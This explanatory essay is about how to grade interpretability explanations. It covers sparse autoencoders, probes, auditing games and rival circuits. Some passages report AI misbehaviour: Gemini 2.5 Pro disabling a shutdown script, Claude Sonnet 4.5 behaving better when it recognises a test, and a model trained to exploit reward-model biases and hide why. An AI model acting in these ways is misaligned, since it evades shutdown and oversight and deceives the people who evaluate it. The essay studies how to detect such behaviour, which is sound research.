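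The comparison should be with the best method that does without the explanation:

gain = (success with the explanation) − (success with the best method that does without it)

Suppose auditors find a planted goal in 30% of attempts by talking to the model, in 50% if they can also search its training data, and in 55% if they get explanations of its activations instead of the data. The explanations improve on the data search by only 5 percentage points, though they seem to add 25 when compared with conversation alone.

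Even a real gain doesn't show that the explanations are right. The tool that produced them may have helped in some other way, for example by drawing attention to odd passages, or the auditors who had it may have been more skilled. One control is to give equally skilled auditors explanations that the same tool produced for a different model. If they still succeed 52% of the time, only 3 points of the gain depend on the explanations being about the model under audit.

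### The case for practical tasks

Buck Shlegeris turned to practical tasks after deciding that he didn't know what causal scrubbing's percentages meant. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had a similar problem with sparse autoencoders. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) say they spent much of 2024 on them and measured progress by how closely the autoencoders reconstructed activations at a given sparsity. Perfect reconstruction would have been an excellent result, but nobody knew what a somewhat smaller error would help anyone do.

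The team now recommends proxy tasks, which are objective tasks on today's models that stand in for a goal researchers can't test directly, such as catching a future model that deceives its developers. A proxy task is good if success on it would convince researchers that they were closer to the goal. A proxy task can also be a test of understanding, such as predicting the effect of an intervention, so recommending proxy tasks doesn't rule out the other tests of an explanation.

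Nanda and colleagues also recommend trying the simplest methods first. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to solve a series of maths problems and sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and concluded that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they told it that shutdown took priority, it always complied. An explanation based on the model's activations would have had to improve on this simpler one.

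Nanda and colleagues' main success story concerns Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted from its activations a direction that represented being tested, the rate rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method. The result is evidence that the method is useful, but if the direction also carried concepts related to misalignment, subtracting it might have caused the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. They doubt that this happened, but consider it an important possibility to check.

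Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on fully understanding models by breaking them into interpretable parts. It now concentrates more on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). One reason is that a model's written reasoning may become a less reliable guide to its behaviour. For example, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

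Reading a model's written reasoning is often the easiest alternative to studying its internals. If that reasoning becomes less informative, internal explanations will offer a larger gain over it, even if they are no more accurate than before. A usefulness score therefore depends on what else is available at the time.

### Objections to grading by usefulness

An explanation can be useful because of a correlation that doesn't hold elsewhere. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that only detects explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now". It could do extremely well on a benchmark full of such admissions and fail on a model that deceives strategically. The system of random highlights that Jacovi and Goldberg imagined would also pass a test of usefulness.

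A true explanation may also have no use yet. Knowing that a small network adds numbers with Fourier transforms doesn't help anyone do addition, but that is no reason to doubt the explanation. One commenter on the DeepMind post made a broader version of this objection, arguing that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how understanding mechanics or evolution would change the world. Nanda and colleagues accept that undirected research may produce the most important insights and want some of the field to pursue it, but they think too many researchers already prefer it.

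*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a forum post, objects that task scores will crowd out understanding. Studying a model's internals takes extra work, and it has to compete with methods that don't require that work. The research that survives will be whatever beats those methods, whether or not it explains anything. This is a reasonable worry about which projects get funded. It is also a reason to report usefulness separately from faithfulness when grading, because failure on a task doesn't show that an explanation is false.

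### Sparse autoencoders against a linear probe

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders could help detect harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B. They compared them with a linear probe, which uses all the numbers in an activation. They expected a classifier based on only a few autoencoder features to work better than the probe on unfamiliar prompts, because it would be less likely to fit accidental patterns in the training data.

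They trained the classifiers on 4,046 prompts. Some of the harmful requests came with jailbreaks, texts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Some harmless prompts paired harmful-looking text with a harmless task, such as counting its words. The final test used 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with new jailbreaks and new harmless tasks, such as repeating the text in capitals.

The score was AUC, here the chance of ranking a harmful prompt above a harmless one. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompt and about 0.999 on new ones. No single autoencoder feature could fit even the training set. A combination of about 20 features did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse than the linear probe on new ones. The researchers had predicted the opposite. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

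To find out why, they trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of each activation. With the original autoencoder, the score fell by 0.002 on familiar test prompts and by 0.048 on the unfamiliar ones. The reconstruction had therefore lost information that mattered mostly for unfamiliar prompts.

This experiment measures how useful the autoencoder is for the task. It doesn't show that the labels on individual features are wrong, because a feature can respond to exactly what its label describes and still not help detect harmful requests. Smith and colleagues could not tell whether the autoencoder had failed to learn the relevant concepts or whether harmful intent isn't a simple combination of concepts. They warned that one failure is weak evidence, since the task may have been a bad fit. They were more concerned that researchers had found so few tasks on which sparse autoencoders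 clearly beat other methods.

The autoencoder did help the researchers find a flaw in their data. One of the best features for separating harmful prompts from harmless ones seemed to respond to question marks, and the researchers realised that only the harmless set contained questions. The accurate explanation gave them something they could check and fix. Fixing the data also helped the linear probe, which might otherwise have learned the same accidental pattern, so the main comparison slightly understates the autoencoder's value.

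Even this advantage may not require an autoencoder. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni and colleagues got similar results by simpler means, such as looking at the texts that most strongly activate a linear probe. Adding autoencoders to a collection of ordinary classifiers also did not consistently improve results. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that the researchers, who had hoped autoencoders would do better, repeatedly found promising results that disappeared once they had found a strong competing method.

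DeepMind's team gave research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority after these results. Nanda and colleagues still consider the autoencoders useful for discovering things nobody thought to look for. A linear probe can't easily do this, because someone has to choose a concept and collect examples of it first.

### Auditing games

Auditing games test this kind of discovery. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded. The team that failed had no access to the model's weights or training data. Nanda and colleagues admire the experiment but point out that a small fraction of the data was obviously suspicious, so some solutions amounted to an elaborate text search. The result therefore depends at least as much on the teams' skill and access as on their explanations of the model's internals.

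Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an automated version of the game to test natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in words. The target was a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku trained to tailor its answers to the biases of reward models, the networks that score a model's answers during training. Its training text included documents about a fictitious Oxford paper that listed 52 such biases, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. Further training taught it to act on 47 of them and to conceal why.

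The auditor was an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It could always talk to the target, and in some conditions it could also read descriptions of activations, inspect sparse autoencoder features or search the training data. To win, the auditor had to show that the target knowingly exploited documented biases, not just notice the chocolate.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, without access to the training data, agents with the descriptions won only 12% to 15% of the time, while agents without them won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help in any condition.

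When agents could search the training data, the results depended on which data they had. If they had only the pretraining text, which contained the fictitious documents, searching worked well and the descriptions added nothing. Agents with data from every stage of training did worse because they wrongly assumed the problem came from the later stages and mostly searched there. This drop was due to the user, in this case an AI agent. Descriptions did help in this condition.

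The wins are evidence that the tool is useful, but weaker evidence that its descriptions are faithful. The model that writes the descriptions started as a copy of the target, so its weights already contained some knowledge of the fictitious paper. When it mentions the Oxford study, that detail may come from the activation or from its own weights. An auditor can use the clue in either case, but the description is an accurate account of the activation only if the detail came from there.

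Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also changed the grading instructions to give credit for evidence from the model's internals, because they thought the earlier instructions undervalued it. The change is reasonable but may favour agents with tools that produce such evidence. They finalised the instructions by grading 22 reports by hand and adjusting the wording until the automated grader agreed with them. The descriptions mostly helped agents connect a behaviour they had already noticed to the idea of reward model bias. They did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours that agents found.

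A real audit provides better evidence about the content of the descriptions. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. When it answered one prompt in Russian, the descriptions referred to Russian before the prompt mentioned vodka, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a translated question with an untranslated answer, and later found such examples in the data. This is only one case, but the explanation led to a prediction about something outside the model that the researchers could check directly.

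### Locating a fact and editing it

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Peter Hase and co-workers tested whether an explanation that correctly locates a fact in a model also identifies the best place to edit it. They located facts with causal tracing, which adds noise to the subject of a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", so that the model no longer gives the right answer. The method then restores the original activations at one place and measures how much of the right answer's probability returns.

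The researchers also edited the MLP weights in different layers to replace one fact with another. Causal tracing was essentially no help in choosing the best layer to edit. They then tried other kinds of edit, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. For one of these, the tracing results were related to the edit's success, but which layer they had edited was a far better predictor.

This measures how useful the location is for choosing where to edit. It does not show that causal tracing was wrong about where the information travels in normal use. Every layer adds to the same residual stream, so an edit elsewhere may overwrite the old answer. For the same reason, a successful edit doesn't prove that the model originally stored the fact in the edited layer.

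The reverse can also happen. In Phi-4, the choice of a plus or minus sign was easy to locate but hard to change. To predict the effect of changing a value, an explanation may need to include what later parts of the network do with that value. Preliminary research in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) suggests that a feature's connections to later parts of the network help predict whether it will steer the model's behaviour. A grader could therefore ask, before anyone makes an edit, for a prediction of which edits will work and what side effects they will have. That would test the explanation itself, whereas a single successful edit may only show that the editing method is powerful.

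## Where the criteria agree and where they part

Incompatible explanations of one behaviour can all pass the same test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows this with a network so small that we can check every possible circuit by hand.

### Two pathways to one answer

The network receives X, which is either 0 or 1. Its two internal components, A and B, both copy X, and its output Y is 1 if at least one of them is 1:

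A = X, B = X, Y = A or B

Y therefore always equals X. A circuit can contain A, B, both or neither. We run a circuit on its own by holding everything outside it at 0.

| | X = 0 | X = 1 | X = 0, but we set A to 1 | X = 0, but we set B to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| {A, B} | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| {A} | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| {B} | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

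On ordinary inputs, {A}, {B} and {A, B} all match the network, so all three are perfectly faithful. Choosing the smallest circuit rules out {A, B} but leaves a tie between {A} and {B}. No other preference for simplicity can break it, because exchanging A and B leaves the network unchanged. All three circuits also satisfy minimality as Wang and colleagues define it.

Intervening on one component at a time does separate {A}, {B} and {A, B}. If X is 0 and we set A to 1, the network outputs 1 but {B} still outputs 0. Setting B to 1 rules out {A} in the same way, so only {A, B} remains. These are interchange interventions, because 1 is the value that A and B have when X is 1. The completeness test also selects {A, B}, as it did for the network with two identical chains.

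The tie also depends on replacing missing parts with 0, the one value that has no effect on an "or". Suppose we test {A} with X = 0 but resample B from a run where X = 1. The output is 1 when it should be 0, so {A} is no longer perfectly faithful. In this network, resampling is enough to identify {A, B}.

### Identifiability

An explanation is identifiable if the available tests single it out from the other candidates. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes this precise. A researcher chooses a set of questions q about the network, such as "what is the output if we set A to 1?", a set of candidate explanations e, and a measure of error D. The score of a candidate is its average error:

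L(e) = average over q of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

The best explanation is identifiable if only one candidate has the lowest L, counting candidates as the same if they differ only in ways the researcher has agreed to ignore. Interchange accuracy is 1 − L when the questions are swaps and the error is 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch.

Identifiability therefore depends on the tests and the candidates as well as the network. When at least one candidate answers every question perfectly, adding questions can rule out some of the perfect candidates but cannot add new ones.

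Ties have two main causes. The candidates may be so flexible that many fit the same observations, as often happens with probes, and the remedy is to restrict the candidates. Or the network may contain several parts that are each sufficient for the behaviour, and the remedy is to try more interventions. We knew which interventions to try in the two-pathway network, but finding the right ones is an unsolved problem in a large network, where a redundant part may matter only in some contexts. If a tie remains, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all the surviving candidates ("either pathway is sufficient") rather than an arbitrary one.

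### Counting rival explanations

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) counts the competing explanations for networks small enough to search almost exhaustively. Its main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

A search of all the possible circuits, done before any interpretation, found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. Listing every way to label each circuit's neurons with logic gates that was consistent with the activations gave 45,543 labellings, an average of about 536 per circuit.

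They then worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons that could store their intermediate values. They found 159 alignment maps with perfect interchange accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

As the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of competing explanations rose from 38 to about 910,000 when the search started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started with algorithms. No network had exactly one labelled circuit, and fewer than 2% had exactly one alignment map. Choosing the sparsest explanation still left more than one candidate.

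These counts overstate the disagreement, because some of the competing explanations are nearly the same. In one network, two of the four algorithms that fit can use the same two neurons and differ only in which of a neuron's values means "true". Other labels differ only for combinations of values that no input can produce. But some explanations really are different. In the same network, either of two neurons could store whether at least one input is 1.

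It's unclear how far these results apply to language models. Networks that had to compute several logic gates at once had fewer rival explanations, at least up to four gates, and a language model performs far more tasks than that. But in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers still contained 3,209 valid circuits. Some untrained networks that happened to compute a logic gate also had several explanations, so training isn't the only source of ties.

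### Rival circuits in language models

Researchers can search a language model for a second circuit, even though they can't list every circuit in it. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for indirect object identification (IOI) circuits while penalising edges used by an earlier circuit. They found two circuits that each ranked the right name above the wrong one on every test prompt, even with everything else set to zero. The circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared only 96, or 4.1% of their combined edges. Across 20 such searches, only 11 edges appeared in every circuit.

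Hanna and colleagues had expected a circuit that was both faithful and complete to be relatively unique. The new circuits don't refute this, because they passed weaker tests. They counted as faithful if they ranked two names correctly, and as complete if the rest of the model did no better than guessing without them.

A circuit with three edges shows how lenient the accuracy test is. It runs from the input through the first MLP and one attention head to the output, and it gets 86.7% of the prompts right. But the head is one of the negative name movers, which lower the right answer's logit in the intact model. Working alone, the head may produce the right answer by suppressing every name in the prompt, and the repeated name most. The circuit would then use a different mechanism from the one Wang and colleagues describe.

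A stricter target made the circuits more alike. With one search method, the least similar pair of IOI circuits overlapped by 6% when circuits only had to favour the right name, and by 34% when they had to match the model's whole output distribution. Chen and colleagues attribute the extra overlap to edges that help with other words, not with the task. We would also expect more overlap if a stricter target rules out some competing circuits.

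The number of rivals also depends on what counts as a part. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) looked at whole attention heads in five models with the same design as GPT-2 small that differ from one another only in random seed. It reports that exactly one pair of heads was sufficient for IOI in each of them, while GPT-2 small needed three. With a cutoff of 0.95, the five models needed two or three heads.

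Different sets of neurons can sometimes change a model's answer in the same way. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) studied two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to Simba and then to Scar. Copying the activations of 12 selected neurons from a question about the first step often made a model prefer "Simba" to "Scar". Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. In 17 of the 28 cases where the whole group changed the preferred answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it alone. This was more common when the model was less confident, though Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the results.

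#### Two analysts, two conclusions

Rival circuits matter most when they lead to contradictory claims. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) searched for IOI circuits in GPT-2 small using 15,840 combinations of ablation method, score, search method and other settings, all taken from published code. Fixed rules then turned each of the 7,561 resulting circuits into a short statement about which layers contributed most and how large the circuit was.

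Two combinations chosen at random gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement, from 41% of the circuits, credited the early layers, and the next most common, from 28%, credited the late layers. Requiring everyone to use the same score reduced the disagreement only to 59.4%.

Much of this disagreement came from differences in circuit size. Among circuits of equal size, the statements differed for 27% of pairs, compared with 42% for random circuits. The searches were therefore finding real structure, but not reliably enough for two analysts to expect the same answer.

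Bayat Makou and colleagues describe their searches for copying circuits as sampling from a group of interchangeable circuits. Mahale's circuits were not interchangeable, since a measure of agreement in their behaviour was close to zero. Bayat Makou and colleagues varied the inputs, while Mahale mainly varied the method of analysis.

### When the worse circuit scores higher

Having several candidates would be less of a problem if the scores ranked them correctly. Geng and colleagues tested this with pairs of equally large circuits, so neither had the advantage of including more of the network. Each circuit received two scores:

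- **Faithfulness** measured how close the circuit's output distribution was to the network's on 100 validation prompts, using KL divergence.
- **Held-out agreement** measured how often the circuit gave the network's answer on 100 other prompts, including when the network was wrong. For a task about dates, it measured how often the circuit gave a valid year.

They treated the circuit with higher held-out agreement as the better one. A pair was misranked if the other circuit had higher faithfulness.

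The first pairs came from replacing parts of a known circuit with parts from outside it, without any search. Even when both scores used resampling, faithfulness misranked 4.4% to 7.8% of these pairs across four language-model tasks. On the dates task, switching faithfulness to zero ablation raised the rate from 4.4% to 53.4%.

They then compared circuits from four automatic search methods. These are the results for the same four tasks with resampling:

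| Search method | Pairs misranked | Average loss in held-out agreement |
|---|---|---|
| EAP, a gradient method | 15.9% | 1.8 points |
| EAP-IG, a refinement of EAP | 24.4% | 1.1 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.9 points |
| Edge-SP, a learned selection of edges | 13.2% | 2.0 points |

The loss is how much agreement a researcher gives up by trusting faithfulness on a misranked pair. Many of these losses are small. Each circuit ran on 100 test prompts with three sets of replacement activations, so on a task with one answer per prompt, one point is three answers out of 300. Two circuits that close might easily swap ranks on a new set of prompts. Larger losses also occur, especially with zero ablation. Among the edited circuits, about two thirds of the misrankings under zero ablation had losses of at least five points, compared with 12% under resampling.

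#### Restoring some of the original signals

Geng and colleagues think this happens because ablation changes the inputs to the remaining parts. A circuit may then score well because it works well with the replacement signals, not because it works the way the network does.

To test this, they chose 100 misranked pairs that had lost at least half a point and stayed misranked on the held-out prompts. For each pair, they restored some of the network's original signals outside the circuits, trying up to 50 random selections. In 96 cases, at least one selection put the better circuit ahead on both sets of prompts. In 60, restoring signals at about 5% of the possible places was enough.

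This is good evidence that the replacement signals contributed to these misrankings. With 50 selections tried, a close ranking could reverse by chance, but the check on held-out prompts makes that less likely. The evidence would be stronger if the same procedure rarely reversed correct rankings. The procedure doesn't provide a better score, because the restored signals may give a circuit information it could not have computed itself.

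Held-out agreement is an imperfect way to decide which circuit is better. To measure it, Geng and colleagues also run the circuit with resampled activations, so they are using one intervention-based score to judge another. In one of their networks with a planted mechanism, the planted circuit gave the network's answer 97.8% of the time, while the EAP-IG circuits averaged 100%, so the correct circuit scored lower than the ones found by search. The study shows that two reasonable scores often disagree, but, as Geng and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't show which circuit is closer to the mechanism.

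### Which tests catch which failures

| Failure | Tests it can pass | What catches it | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| The circuit omits a redundant pathway | Faithfulness with zero ablation; minimality | Completeness; interventions on single components | The network survives damage that breaks the circuit |
| Errors cancel on average | Average faithfulness; loss recovered | Scores for each prompt; adding detail to a causal scrubbing hypothesis | An average hides errors in opposite directions |
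| The explanation names a correlated feature | Causal scrubbing, interchange interventions and held-out prompts from the same source | Inputs that separate the two features | Both features permit the same swaps until they come apart |
| The alignment map is too flexible | Interchange accuracy, sometimes even on new inputs | Random networks; ablating the proposed location; testing absurd variables | The map can create an effect the network doesn't normally use, as with parasite features |
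| The explanation fails on shifted inputs | Any test on the original kind of prompt | Altered templates and adversarial prompts | The network may use other parts for another version of the task |
| The explanation is too large | Faithfulness; completeness; causal scrubbing | Minimality; description length | A copy of the network makes no errors |
| A random network would do as well | Label scores; probe accuracy | The same analysis on random networks | The result doesn't depend on what training produced |

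Choosing the wrong one of two correlated features can change a practical conclusion. In Lee and colleagues' hypothetical translation model, a neuron that detects doctors would mean that the model treats doctors as male by default, while a neuron that detects men would only reflect a gender that the sentence already specifies.

Failure on shifted inputs can also be one-sided, with one task's circuit working on a second task while the second task's circuit fails on the first. Rai and colleagues point out that in such cases one mechanism may contain the other, or the two may partly overlap. Hanna and colleagues attribute one case to circuit size. Their circuit for completing phrases such as "diamonds, and other" with a category scored 0.61 on naming the country a capital belongs to, while the much smaller circuit for capitals scored only 0.2 on categories. Success on a second task is therefore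 weak evidence of a shared mechanism unless the circuit is small.

Other criteria conflict. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) recommends that a circuit be consistent, with mostly the same parts recurring across prompts, and specific to its task. In five language models, circuits made of large components were consistent but not specific, because different tasks used mostly the same MLP blocks. Circuits made of neurons were specific but not consistent. A grader who checks only one of these criteria will therefore favour whichever kind of circuit meets it.

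### Tests that agree because they share an assumption

Passing several tests is weaker evidence if they all depend on the same assumption. Yavuz gives a clear example from a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, that answered questions about capital cities by choosing between two options. A group of 12 neurons passed four checks:

- Setting the neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%.
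- Setting 12 random neurons to zero had almost no effect.
- The effects of the individual neurons added up almost exactly to the effect of the group.
- The group also reduced the preference for the right answer by 24% on ten new questions.

Replacing these neurons' activations with ones from other capital questions had almost no effect on the answer. The activations were nearly the same for every question, so setting them to zero removed a constant that the model relied on. Neither test showed that the neurons carried information about any particular city or helped the model recall the right capital.

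All four checks used zero ablation, so none could reveal the problem. The neurons do matter, and an explanation of the whole computation might need to include them, but it would be wrong to describe them as storing the answer.

Agreement among several scoring formulas can also give false reassurance. Geng and colleagues repeated their comparison using differences in logits and in probabilities instead of KL divergence, and found a similar rate of misranking. In 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons between search results on the language-model tasks, all three formulas favoured the worse circuit. The formulas used the same runs of each circuit, so any distortion from the replacement signals could affect all of them.

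A second test adds evidence only if some wrong explanation would pass the first but fail the second. Resampling meets this condition for the neurons in the capitals task.

### One true mechanism or useful models?

Researchers disagree about whether it is a problem when explanations score equally well. Realists hold that a network implements a particular algorithm and that an explanation should identify it. Pragmatists treat explanations as simplified models and judge them by how well they serve particular purposes, such as predicting or controlling the network's behaviour.

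The rival IOI circuits seem to count against realism. Chen and colleagues conclude that a model supports a task through many coexisting mechanisms and each circuit is one valid version among many. In their theoretical argument, they treat the output as roughly a sum of contributions from the edges. There are so many possible sets of edges that different sets will have nearly the same sum. If one answer leads by a clear margin, small differences between the sums won't change which answer the model gives.

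This explains why many circuits can pass a faithfulness test, but it doesn't show that the network has many separate mechanisms. In the two-pathway network, {A} and {B} each work alone, yet the network has one mechanism that contains both. A realist could likewise say that the IOI circuits are pieces of one larger mechanism, but that mechanism may be too large to understand. The 20 circuits that Chen and colleagues found for IOI together included 7,382 different edges, nearly a quarter of those in the model.

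For a pragmatist, {A} answers "which parts are enough to produce the output?" well and "what happens if we set B to 1?" badly. Méloux and colleagues compare rival explanations to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. The comparison is imperfect because physicists can translate between the two versions, while nobody has shown how to translate between two IOI circuits that share 4% of their edges. The circuits may also make different predictions about interventions.

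*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes the pragmatic side but doesn't accept that usefulness alone is enough. We choose the questions, candidate explanations and error measure to suit our purposes, but how well each candidate then does is a fact about the network. Tests of usefulness also need controls, because a random network might support the same performance on a practical task.

Realists and pragmatists grade tied explanations differently. A realist should treat an unresolved tie as a sign that the explanation is unfinished, and look for interventions that would break it. A pragmatist can accept several explanations, but should state the questions before testing and make no claims about other questions. Asking fewer questions can't make an explanation unique, because more candidates will pass. Both need to know whether the tests identify a single explanation, because otherwise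 a realist can't claim to have found the mechanism and a pragmatist can't tell whether the evidence supports one explanation or several.

For some purposes, people need to agree on a conclusion even if they don't agree on a circuit. European Union law requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document the system's general logic, and Mahale argues that two competent auditors should reach the same conclusion about the same system. The proposed standard requires at least 80% of reasonable analysis settings to produce the same statement, or 90% or 95% under stricter versions. For IOI in GPT-2 small, the most common statement appeared in 41% of settings. A pragmatist could accept two different circuits here, but not contradictory answers about which layers perform the task.
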